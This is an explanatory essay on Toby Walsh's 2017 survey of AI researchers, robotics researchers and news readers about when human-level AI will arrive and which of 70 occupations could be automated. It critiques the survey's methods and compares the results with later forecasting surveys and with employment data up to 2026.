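# Toby Walsh's 2017 survey of AI experts, robotics experts and the public on human-level AI and jobs

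## How the survey was designed and who answered it

In January and February 2017 Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at UNSW Sydney, asked 849 people which of 70 occupations machines could take over within two decades, and by what year computers would match people at most professions. The respondents were 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of a news website, whom Walsh called non-experts. The researchers named fewer occupations than the readers and gave later dates. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to prepare for automation than the public feared.

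Walsh studied mathematics and physics at Cambridge and artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. His research is in automated reasoning (using programs to draw logical conclusions), constraint programming (finding solutions that satisfy many conditions at once, as in timetabling) and social choice (combining many people's preferences into one decision).

The survey ran from 20 January to 5 February 2017. Walsh released the results that June as a preprint, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. The journal version, under the same title, went online in June 2018 and appeared in the October 2018 issue of the *International Journal of Automation and Computing*, so some citations give 2017 and others 2018. *Walsh 2017 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that collects forecasts about AI, wrongly places the survey in 2016 in its opening but gives the correct months further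 down the page.

Walsh wanted to know whether people who expect human-level AI to arrive later also expect machines to take over fewer jobs. He also suspected that an earlier, much-cited survey had sampled too many enthusiasts, and conjectured that researchers in mainstream AI and robotics would be more cautious. He took his materials for both questions from existing studies, which caused some of the survey's weaknesses.

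### The studies Walsh built on

The list of jobs came from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". Together with a group of machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne read the descriptions of 70 occupations in O*NET, a US government database of jobs. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks and 0 if not, which gave 37 ones and 33 zeros. They then trained a program on these labels and nine O*NET measures, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to assign a probability of automation to each of 702 occupations. They counted every occupation above 0.7 as high risk, but did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear.

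Since the rest of Frey and Osborne's results depended on those 70 labels, Walsh asked much larger groups to classify the same occupations. He noted that the program reproduced the labels well, and the ranking in Frey and Osborne's appendix confirms this. Of the 37 occupations they had labelled automatable, 30 scored above 0.7, as did only two of the other 33 (waiters, and hunters and trappers). But the program could reproduce the labels well even if they were wrong. Frey and Osborne had labelled only the occupations they felt surest about, which they thought protected against bias. The American Action Forum objected in *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence* that this merely selects the jobs on which everyone agrees. The objection also applies to Walsh's survey. His 70 occupations are not a representative sample of the labour market, so classifying 30 of them as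 at risk does not mean that 43% of jobs are at risk. Walsh did not claim this, and he left the effect on unemployment for future work.

For his question about dates, Walsh used a definition from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey from 2012 and 2013. They had coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to "carry out most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They wanted to avoid the associations of existing terms such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the name for research that aims directly at a machine with broad, human-like ability. They later thought they should have said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Walsh kept their definition, so his question has the same ambiguity.

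Müller and Bostrom asked four groups for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Group | Answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
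| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Walsh objected that 72 of the 170 answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey came from an AGI conference, where people might be expected to believe that human-level AI will arrive early, and only 29 from leading AI researchers. He took the AGI group's high response rate as a further sign of enthusiasm. The 72 answers in fact came from two conferences held jointly, and the 170 are answers rather than people, because Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups twice. The table partly supports Walsh. The AGI group gave the earliest 50% and 90% dates, but the most-cited authors' dates were only ten years later at 50% and five years later at 90%, so the AGI group's enthusiasm could not account for a gap of several decades.

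Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had investigated a similar suspicion a year before Walsh. According to AI Impacts's *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 193 of its Fellows, senior researchers honoured for sustained contributions, a single question on his behalf: when "we will achieve Superintelligence", meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

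Etzioni presented this as evidence against Bostrom's warnings. Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the earlier survey had already pointed to this result, since more than half of its respondents had put even a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and still worried about the risk. Walsh thought the question was ambiguous and the four options were too coarse to compare with other results, so he used Müller and Bostrom's three probabilities instead.

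### The questionnaire

The first seven of the survey's eight questions each listed ten occupations to classify, with a link to a description of the work and skills involved in each. Walsh arranged the lists by the probabilities that Frey and Osborne's program had assigned. The first list had the five occupations most at risk and the five least at risk, and each later list moved closer to the middle of the ranking. The order within each list was random. Going by Frey and Osborne's published ranking, the high-risk occupations in the first list were insurance underwriters, data entry keyers, loan officers, credit analysts and claims adjusters, and the low-risk ones were physicians, dentists, social service managers, preschool teachers and clergy. The seventh list contained occupations the program was less certain about, including economists, cost estimators, bus drivers and dishwashers. Walsh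 put the easy cases first so that people would be less likely to give up and better prepared for the hard ones.

This is sensible, but the first lists could encourage respondents to split the jobs evenly, with five at risk and five safe, a side effect that Walsh does not discuss. A respondent who kept doing this would classify 35 of the 70 jobs as at risk. All three groups saw the same lists, so any such bias would distort the totals more than the differences between groups.

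A more serious problem is that Walsh asked a different question from Frey and Osborne. They had considered whether state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could perform every task of a job, and they set no deadline. Walsh describes their labels as judgements about the next two decades, the period he gave his own respondents. He also does not print the exact wording of his question. He sometimes describes occupations as "at risk" of automation and sometimes as "likely to be automated", and a careful respondent could well answer those two questions differently. His comparison of the new counts with the original 37 is therefore loose.

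The eighth question asked when there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. For each, respondents picked one of eight answers: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100, or never. Walsh estimated medians by interpolating between these dates. For example, if 40% of a group answered 2040 or earlier and 60% answered 2050 or earlier, the median would be 2045. This works less well for "after 2100", which has no end date, and Walsh does not explain how he handled it.

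Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year up to 5000. They left "never" out of their averages, although 16.5% of respondents chose it when asked for the year by which human-level AI would be 90% likely. Walsh's curves end with a step for "never". If his medians count those answers, as the curves suggest, they are somewhat later than Müller and Bostrom's method would have made them. Müller and Bostrom also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, a condition that Walsh does not mention.

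Everyone answered the question about HLMI after making 70 decisions about automation. Someone who has just marked 50 occupations as likely to be automated may feel bound to name an earlier date than someone who has marked 15. This weakens the test of Walsh's first idea, because a wish to be consistent could by itself produce a link between early dates and long lists of jobs. Müller and Bostrom had also put a question before theirs, about which research approaches mattered most, to make people think about what HLMI would involve. Walsh could have checked for an order effect by asking half of each group the date question first, but he reports no such check.

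### The three groups

The AI researchers had published at one of two large, selective conferences, the AAAI conference in 2015 or the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2011. They were a reasonable cross-section of academic AI at the time, but the group may have been skewed because Walsh did not draw on NIPS or ICML, the main machine learning conferences, and because the IJCAI papers were nearly six years old. Such a skew would matter because Walsh gave recent progress in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, as a reason to expect earlier dates than in 2012.

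The robotics researchers were Fellows of the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, and authors from its 2016 robotics conference, ICRA. In the preprint, Walsh says he kept sending questionnaires to this group until he had at least 100 replies. This explains why the total, 101, is so close to a round number, but not how many people he had to ask. The journal version omits the sentence about this method.

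Walsh gives no response rate for either group of experts. This is the most important gap in the paper, especially since he had used response rates to question Müller and Bostrom's sample. They had published a rate for each group and had also followed up with 28 people who had not replied, to find out whether sceptics were staying away. Only three then answered, too few to tell. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". It is unknown how many of the researchers Walsh approached felt the same. A low rate would not have been unusual. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, it had 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, or 15%, but readers can at least use that rate to judge how much room there is for bias.

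Walsh's survey also had no AGI group. To test whether other researchers are more cautious, he had to compare his 2017 answers with those Müller and Bostrom had collected four years earlier. Their survey offered different answer options and asked a different question first. Any of these differences could shift the predicted dates. Comparing Walsh's experts with his non-experts avoids this problem, because both groups answered the same questions within about the same two weeks, but the way he found the non-experts creates other problems.

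The public respondents came through an article that Walsh wrote for The Conversation, a website where academics publish news and comment. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, republished it. The article appeared on the last day of a three-week match in which Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four of the world's best poker players. Walsh listed earlier human defeats at backgammon, chess and Go, wrote that AI was starting to take over in narrow domains, and asked whether computers would "eventually take over all the jobs". He then quoted the 47% figure, mentioned some limitations of the Oxford study behind it, and invited readers to improve on the study by completing his survey. Respondents could nominate a charity to receive a donation.

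Walsh's article was very likely to attract people impressed by AI and to incline them to predict early dates. Directly after the invitation, he named jobs he saw as clearly under threat, including taxi driver, which was one of the 70 occupations in the survey. He also advised people to rely on creativity and emotional intelligence, two of Frey and Osborne's three barriers to automation. Reading this just before the survey may explain part of the gap between the readers' answers and the researchers'. Walsh describes the article openly in the paper but does not consider this possibility, and he treats the readers' answers as the expectations of "the public".

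Walsh reports that 36% of The Conversation's readers were in Australia and 29% in the United States, that 85% had a degree, that 59% were under 44 and that 40% reported an income of $100,000 or more. AI Impacts treats these as facts about the 548 people who took the survey, which is probably a mistake, because Walsh introduces the figures as describing the website's readers and none of his eight questions asked about age, education or income. He also thought it "reasonable to suppose" that most of the 548 did not work in AI or robotics. He was very likely right, but he had not asked them. The number of respondents is also uncertain for half of the survey, because his results on occupations cover only 473 of the 548. The other 75 may have left some of the lists unfinished, though Walsh does not say so.

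## When each group expected human-level AI, and how that compares with later evidence

The AI and robotics experts expected the chance of HLMI to reach 50% in the 2060s, while readers of The Conversation expected this in 2039. The table gives the medians Walsh reported.

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
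| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The experts' dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI were 7 to 9 years later than the readers'. The gap was 22 to 26 years for a 50% chance and 49 to 58 years for a 90% chance. The two expert groups' dates differed little.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Walsh's readers gave similar dates for 10% and 50%, but a date 15 years earlier for 90%. The readers were more optimistic than a comparison of dates alone would show, because Walsh asked them about four years after Müller and Bostrom asked theirs. They expected to wait only 22 years for a 50% chance, compared with 27 or 28 years for Müller and Bostrom's respondents.

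### How Walsh calculated the medians

Nobody who took the survey could answer "2061", which comes from Walsh's interpolation between the listed years. Some invented shares show how it could arise. Suppose 39% of the AI experts chose 2050 or earlier for their 50% date, and 64% chose 2075 or earlier. The halfway mark then lies 11 percentage points into a step of 25 points, and the median is

2050 + 25 × (0.50 − 0.39) / (0.64 − 0.39) = 2061.

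If both shares were four points lower, the result would be 2065, the robotics experts' date. A four-point difference between groups of 200 and 101 people means very little.

The method assumes that people who chose 2075 had dates spread evenly between 2050 and 2075 in mind. Some may instead have picked the nearest option, choosing 2050 if they were thinking of 2060. If everyone did this, the same invented shares would give a median of about 2073. The experts' dates would still be later than the readers', but the exact years are not very reliable. The readers' 10% date is only one year after 2025, the earliest option, so a large minority of readers must have chosen 2025, and some of them might have preferred an earlier year.

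The experts' 90% dates are the weakest figures in the table, because both depend on what year Walsh assigned to "after 2100", which is not stated. For example, if 45% of a group chose 2100 or earlier and another 28% chose "after 2100", the median would be 2109 if "after 2100" were counted as 2150, and 2118 if it were counted as 2200. The experts' dates therefore show only that fewer than half of the experts expected HLMI to be 90% likely by 2100. Even so, their median dates are at least 40 years later than the readers'.

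Walsh titled his 2018 book *2062* after the experts' 50% date, which lies between the AI experts' 2061 and the robotics experts' 2065. The typical expert thought HLMI was as likely to arrive after that year as before it, although the title makes 2062 look like a predicted arrival date.

### Other surveys of AI researchers

The closest comparison is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed 352 researchers in May and June 2016. All had published at NIPS or ICML, the two machine learning conferences missing from Walsh's sample. The survey defined HLMI more strictly, as machines doing "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whereas Walsh asked about most professions, at the level of a typical person, and did not mention cost. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, by 2061. When comparing their results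 with Walsh's, Grace and colleagues instead gave 2057, apparently the median of the individual answers, and concluded that experts outside machine learning held much the same views.

This conclusion is doubtful, because a stricter definition should produce later dates, as Grace and colleagues point out in their appendix. If machine learning researchers gave the same date for a harder milestone, they were probably more optimistic than Walsh's experts, unless respondents paid little attention to the definition. The machine learning researchers' 10% date was 2025, eight to ten years before that of Walsh's experts and a year before that of his readers. Part of this difference comes from the method, because Grace and colleagues averaged whole probability curves, and a few very early forecasts make the 10% point of an averaged curve earlier by more than they move a median. Even so, hundreds of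 machine learning researchers gave nearly the same 10% date as the readers, so the readers' date was not obviously naive.

Experts in the 2016 survey also differed widely among themselves. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. This 44-year gap is much larger than the gap between the dates Walsh's experts and his readers gave for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Walsh's questionnaire did not ask where people had studied, and a different mix of countries might have moved his dates considerably.

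AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list the group updated until 2024, allows a comparison over a longer period, though the surveys it lists use different definitions and methods.

| Year | Researchers surveyed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors | 2025 | 2061 | not listed |
| 2017 | Walsh's AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| 2018 | Researchers from ICML, IJCAI and a conference on human-level AI | 2046 | 2074 | 2117 |
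| 2019 | NIPS and ICML authors | 2039 | 2059 | 2119 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML authors | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
| 2023 | Authors from six leading venues | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |

Walsh's 50% date was thus typical of its time. The 90% dates span almost two centuries, which is another reason to put little weight on his.

AI Impacts ran surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. The 50% date changed by one year over the first six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that they collected the 2023 answers that October, after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. Their 2,778 respondents included researchers who had published at AAAI and IJCAI, the conferences Walsh had used. These researchers held similar opinions to those who had published at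 NeurIPS and ICML, so the earlier dates were not peculiar to machine learning specialists.

### How the wording of a question moves the date

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, although the two should arrive at nearly the same time, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of those tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years.

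Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. They note that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that respondents considered several occupations before dating full automation, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult jobs may make people more cautious. Walsh's respondents had just considered 70 occupations, so the same effect could have made their dates later than if the question had been asked on its own. As the previous section explained, a wish to be consistent could instead have led those who had marked many jobs to give earlier dates.

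The form of the question also affects the answers. Half of the 2023 respondents named the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, as Walsh's respondents had. The others gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's within 34 years. Walsh's 2061 is therefore best compared with the first group's date, about 2040, rather than the combined 2047. In late 2023, researchers answering in Walsh's format gave almost the same date as his readers had, and for a more demanding definition of HLMI.

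*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which reviews these surveys, mixes up their definitions. It attaches Walsh's wording, "most human professions", to the 2047 date, but the people who gave that date were asked about every task.

A more basic objection is that surveys should not ask researchers for dates at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that such surveys treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hide the uncertainty and diversity of opinion normal in science. They prefer questions about researchers' own field, and cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Their criticism applies more to how people quote these surveys than to Walsh's question, which let each person express uncertainty by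 giving dates for three probabilities. But a single median hides disagreements as large as the one between Asian and North American researchers.

### Whether experts still expect later dates than the public

On the available evidence, the gap between experts and the public has reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the survey, which had 339 experts at the time. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the American public, weighted to match the population.

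The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most recent results on timelines, from April and May 2026. Respondents forecast when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The public also expected AI to matter less by 2040 than the experts did. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, the experts' average was 8.06 and the public's 7.25. Nine months earlier the averages had been 7.86 and 7.18, so the experts' had risen more.

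The institute did not publish a date for AGI from the public, so its results do not repeat Walsh's comparison. Its experts, who include economists and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, gave a median date of 2050. The institute had asked them when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that it would. AGI here means a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

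The first condition, that AGI arrives before 2100, can be roughly removed. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% of the cases in which AGI arrives before then, because 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. The panel's conditional dates were 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%, so the date for an overall chance of 50% is about halfway between them, around 2057. That is close to Walsh's 2061. But the panel's standard of skill is much higher than that of a typical worker, and its definition leaves out physical work, so the similar dates do not show that expert opinion has stayed the same.

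A Swedish survey provides some evidence about the public alone. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 people by web and on paper. Only 28.4% expected AGI, and the typical projection was more than 20 years away, whereas the median reader in Walsh's survey had given human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 22 years.

The reversal has two plausible explanations. Experts have brought their dates forward since 2017, as the AI Impacts surveys show, and Walsh's self-selected readers were a very different public from the people surveyed later. Without a representative sample from 2017, it is impossible to say how much each explains. The Swedish and American results make it risky to treat Walsh's 2039 as the date the general public expected.

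Caution has not proved to be a sign of expertise either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Todd is a member of the panel and had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he was not a neutral judge, but he says his own forecasts were also too slow. He had predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, in 2030, but it had already reached 94% in September 2026.

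### How near AI is to HLMI in late 2026

Walsh ended his paper by naming three areas in which robotics and AI still had fundamental difficulties: manipulation, common-sense reasoning and natural language understanding. Natural language understanding is no longer the barrier it was in 2017. By May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, according to figures from the evaluator METR quoted by the Forecasting Research Institute. Such tasks require a system to follow detailed written instructions.

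Common-sense reasoning is harder to measure, but more specialised kinds of reasoning have advanced much faster than researchers expected. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel still gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October OpenAI also claimed to have solved hundreds of other long-standing problems.

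None of these achievements involves handling physical objects, and Walsh's definition covers most professions, including manual ones. Respondents to the 2023 survey put both wiring a house and solving the Millennium problems among the more distant milestones, but success at one is little evidence about the other. Machines could match people at nearly all desk work and still fall short of Walsh's HLMI if enough professions depend on manual skill. Todd also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. That is weaker evidence, because HLMI depends on what machines can do, and employers may take years to make use of it.

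Some forecasters expect the remaining progress towards human-level AI to come quickly because AI will take over AI research. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies stated that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. In the 2016 survey, machine learning researchers expected their own job to be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied. Hardly anyone in the field would have taken the 2027 forecast seriously ten years ago, though it may be wrong and its milestone is much narrower than HLMI.

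The readers' 10% date has now arrived without HLMI, at least if manual professions count. This does not refute their forecast, because someone who gives an event a 10% chance by 2026 expects it not to have happened by then. Judging whether 10% was the right number would take a large collection of such forecasts. The absence of HLMI should, however, slightly lower their estimates for later dates. A person who gave 10% by 2026 and 50% by 2039 put 40% on the years in between. Ruling out the first 10% leaves 90%, so the chance of HLMI by 2039 becomes 0.40 / 0.90, or 44%.

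The experts' forecast of 2061 is equally hard to refute with a single event, since HLMI in either 2050 or 2075 would be compatible with it. Arrival before 2033 would count heavily against it, because the typical expert in both groups gave that no more than a 10% chance, while the typical reader gave it considerably more. Until then the evidence is indirect. Some milestones, such as those in mathematics, seem to have arrived decades before researchers expected them, and researchers have revised their own forecasts. So far, both suggest that 2061 was too late. The forecast is most likely to prove right if progress in robotic manipulation is slow.

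## Which jobs each group thought could be automated, and what has happened since

Both groups of experts thought machines could take over more than 40% of the 70 occupations within two decades. The non-experts put the share at just over half. The table shows how many occupations the members of each group marked. It includes only 473 of the 548 non-experts.

| Group | People counted | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
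|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 29 | 10.1 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 33 | 10.8 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 37 | 10.9 |

Walsh compared the means with t-tests, which estimate how often a gap at least as large would appear by chance if two groups had the same mean. A gap as large as the one between the robotics and AI experts would appear about one time in ten (p = 0.096), so he could not rule out chance. With only 101 robotics researchers, the test could easily have missed a real difference of one or two occupations. Gaps as large as those between each expert group and the non-experts would appear less than one time in 10,000 (p < 0.0001).

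Such a low p-value means the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure the gap's size. The AI experts and non-experts differed by 5.4 occupations on average, about half a standard deviation. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about 31% of the AI experts marked more occupations than the average non-expert.

Walsh gives the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' mean as 29.6 in the text and 29.9 in the table. The standard deviation supports the figure in the text, because 1.96 × 10.8 / √200 is 1.5, and 31.1 − 1.5 = 29.6.

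The median non-expert marked 37 occupations as at risk, the same number that Frey and Osborne had labelled automatable. Walsh wrote in *More than programming?* (2023), a book chapter on AI and skills, that the non-experts "agreed almost exactly" with those labels. Equal totals do not show this, because two people can each mark 37 occupations and disagree about many of them. For example, Frey and Osborne had labelled economists safe, but 39% of the non-experts marked them at risk.

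### The occupations in dispute

Walsh published separate results for the four occupations on which experts and non-experts differed most. The last column gives the official forecasts he quoted for ten-year growth in US employment.

| Occupation | Experts | Non-experts | Forecast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 12% | 39% | 5–9% |
| Electrical engineer | 6% | 33% | 5–9% |
| Technical writer | 31% | 54% | 10–14% |
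| Civil engineer | 6% | 30% | 10–14% |

The gap was around 20 percentage points for law clerks, lawyers, physicians and surgeons, and market research analysts and marketing specialists. The widest disagreements were therefore about professional work, much of it done at a desk. A group's mean is the sum of the shares of its members who marked each occupation, so the four gaps in the table add up to about one occupation. The average non-expert marked about six more occupations than the average expert, so the other five or so come from smaller gaps across the remaining 66.

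Walsh sided with the experts on all four jobs. He thought software might take over an electrical engineer's technical drawing, but not designing instruments or coordinating manufacturing, and he expected much the same for civil engineers. He questioned the 43% risk that Frey and Osborne's program calculated for economists, but gave little reason beyond the growth forecast. He disagreed with Frey and Osborne about technical writers, whose job they had labelled automatable and their program had rated at 89% risk. Walsh thought technical writers "should have few fears" because computers could write short news reports but were a long way from writing long, detailed technical documents.

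His points about tasks are better evidence than the growth forecasts, because employment in an occupation can grow while machines take over much of the work, if lower costs raise demand. The forecasts also covered only one decade, and Walsh had asked about two.

### Why early dates went with long lists

Walsh also plotted the number of occupations people marked as automatable against the year by which they thought HLMI would be 50% likely. Those who gave later years marked fewer occupations on average. He concluded that the experts' later dates could explain their caution about jobs.

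The link shows that people's beliefs were consistent with each other, not that they were accurate. Someone who underestimates the speed of progress will give a date that is too late and a list that is too short, so their answers will be consistent but wrong. Walsh also appears to have pooled the three groups. If so, some of the trend comes from the non-experts giving earlier dates and longer lists, and it may be weaker among the experts alone. He reports no correlation that would settle this.

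The experts' two answers are also less consistent than the trend suggests. The median AI expert marked 33 of the 70 occupations, three short of a majority, as automatable by 2037. Yet the AI experts did not expect an even chance of machines matching people at most professions until 2061, 24 years later. This difference may arise because the 70 occupations do not represent all professions, or because 33 specialised machines might each take over one job long before a single computer could do them all. Some respondents may also have marked a job as "at risk" without expecting machines to do it as well as a typical worker.

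### Why a count of occupations does not predict unemployment

Walsh's survey counts occupations without weighting them by how many people they employ. It gives economists, with fewer than 20,000 jobs in the United States, as much weight as civil engineers, with almost 370,000. The share of occupations that could be automated can therefore differ widely from the share of jobs, and from any rise in unemployment. For example, in an economy with 1,000 workers in 70 occupations, half the occupations might employ only 100 people in total. If machines could do the work of those 35 occupations, 50% of occupations could be automated but only 10% of jobs. If employers kept people in half of those jobs anyway, and 30 of the 50 displaced workers found other work, unemployment would rise by 20 people, or two percentage points. If machines could do the work of the other 35 occupations instead, the count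 of occupations would be the same, but 900 jobs could be automated.

A second objection is to classifying whole occupations. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) argued that even high-risk occupations often contain many tasks that are hard to automate, and that people with the same job title do different things. One bookkeeper may spend the day entering figures, while another spends half of it advising clients. They estimated the risk from workers' tasks and found that an average of 9% of jobs were automatable across 21 countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. Frey and Osborne's figure for the United States was 47%. Walsh's respondents also had to give one answer for each occupation, so his counts are open to the same criticism.

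Walsh accepts part of this argument. He doubts that every part of an accountant's job will disappear, although Frey and Osborne had labelled accountants automatable. But he does not find partial automation very reassuring. If software could do a quarter of lawyers' work and the amount of legal work stayed the same, only three quarters of the lawyers would be needed. He also expects one person to be able to supervise several autonomous trucks remotely and take over when they get into difficulty.

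How many people lose their jobs depends on whether demand for the work grows. Walsh distinguishes "closed" jobs, which have a fixed amount of work, from "open" ones, which expand as they become cheaper to do. Customers file only so many insurance claims, so automating the processing reduces the need for staff, but a chemist with better tools can do more chemistry. Most jobs are somewhere in between. Cheaper legal advice, for instance, could bring experienced lawyers more clients while leaving little work for new graduates.

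Walsh gives further reasons why 47% of jobs at risk would not mean 47% unemployment. Passengers may want a pilot on board even if a computer can fly the plane, new technology creates new jobs, and people may work shorter weeks or retire. But he adds that no economic law guarantees enough new work. The number of working horses and mules in the United States grew for decades while railways took over some of their work, reaching more than 21 million in 1900, but fell to only three million by 1960.

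In 2016 Walsh guessed that automation would cause at most 25% unemployment, which is far below 47% but about as high as US unemployment at the worst of the Great Depression. The more hopeful conclusion of his survey paper was that society might have more time to adapt. The job counts give this limited support, since the experts still expected machines to be capable of about 30 of the 70 occupations by 2037. The conclusion depends mainly on whether the experts' later dates for HLMI were right.

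### The disputed occupations since 2017

Almost half of the two decades has passed. Walsh asked which jobs machines could take over, not how many people would lose their jobs, so employment figures are an imperfect test of the answers. They still show where automation may be starting to affect employment.

Technical writers have fared worst of the four. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Writers*, a profile updated in August 2026, lists 46,400 jobs in 2025. O*NET's *National Employment Trends* gives 56,400 for 2024, from the bureau's previous round of projections. Some of this 18% drop may come from revised estimates, but the new round did not lower the figure for every occupation. The number of jobs for electrical engineers rose from 192,000, according to O*NET, to 199,700. Technical writers' median pay also fell slightly, from $91,670 in May 2024 to $90,390 in May 2025, while the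 median for all workers rose by 3%.

The growth forecast Walsh relied on, 10–14% over a decade, has also fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later forecast 4% for 2023 to 2033 and now forecasts 1% for 2025 to 2035, adding that AI tools may slow growth by making each writer more productive. Walsh's technical argument has failed too, because language models now write long, detailed technical documents. The 54% of non-experts who thought the job could be automated within two decades were closer to right about what computers would be able to do than the 69% of experts who did not. But tens of thousands of people still do the work, and the bureau does not expect the occupation to disappear.

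The experts' answers look better for the other three occupations, at least if employment is the measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Economists* forecasts 5% growth from 2025 to 2035, and its *Electrical and Electronics Engineers* forecasts 10% for electrical engineers. Its *Civil Engineers* forecasts 5% from 2024 to 2034, the most recent figure for that occupation. All three exceed the 3% forecast for all occupations. But the bureau bases these forecasts largely on demand, such as spending on infrastructure and the need for new electronics, so they are weak evidence of how much of an engineer's work a machine could already do.

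### Call centres and the wider job market

The effect of AI on employment is clearer in call centres than in any of these professions. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, put global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after not falling once in the previous 62. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

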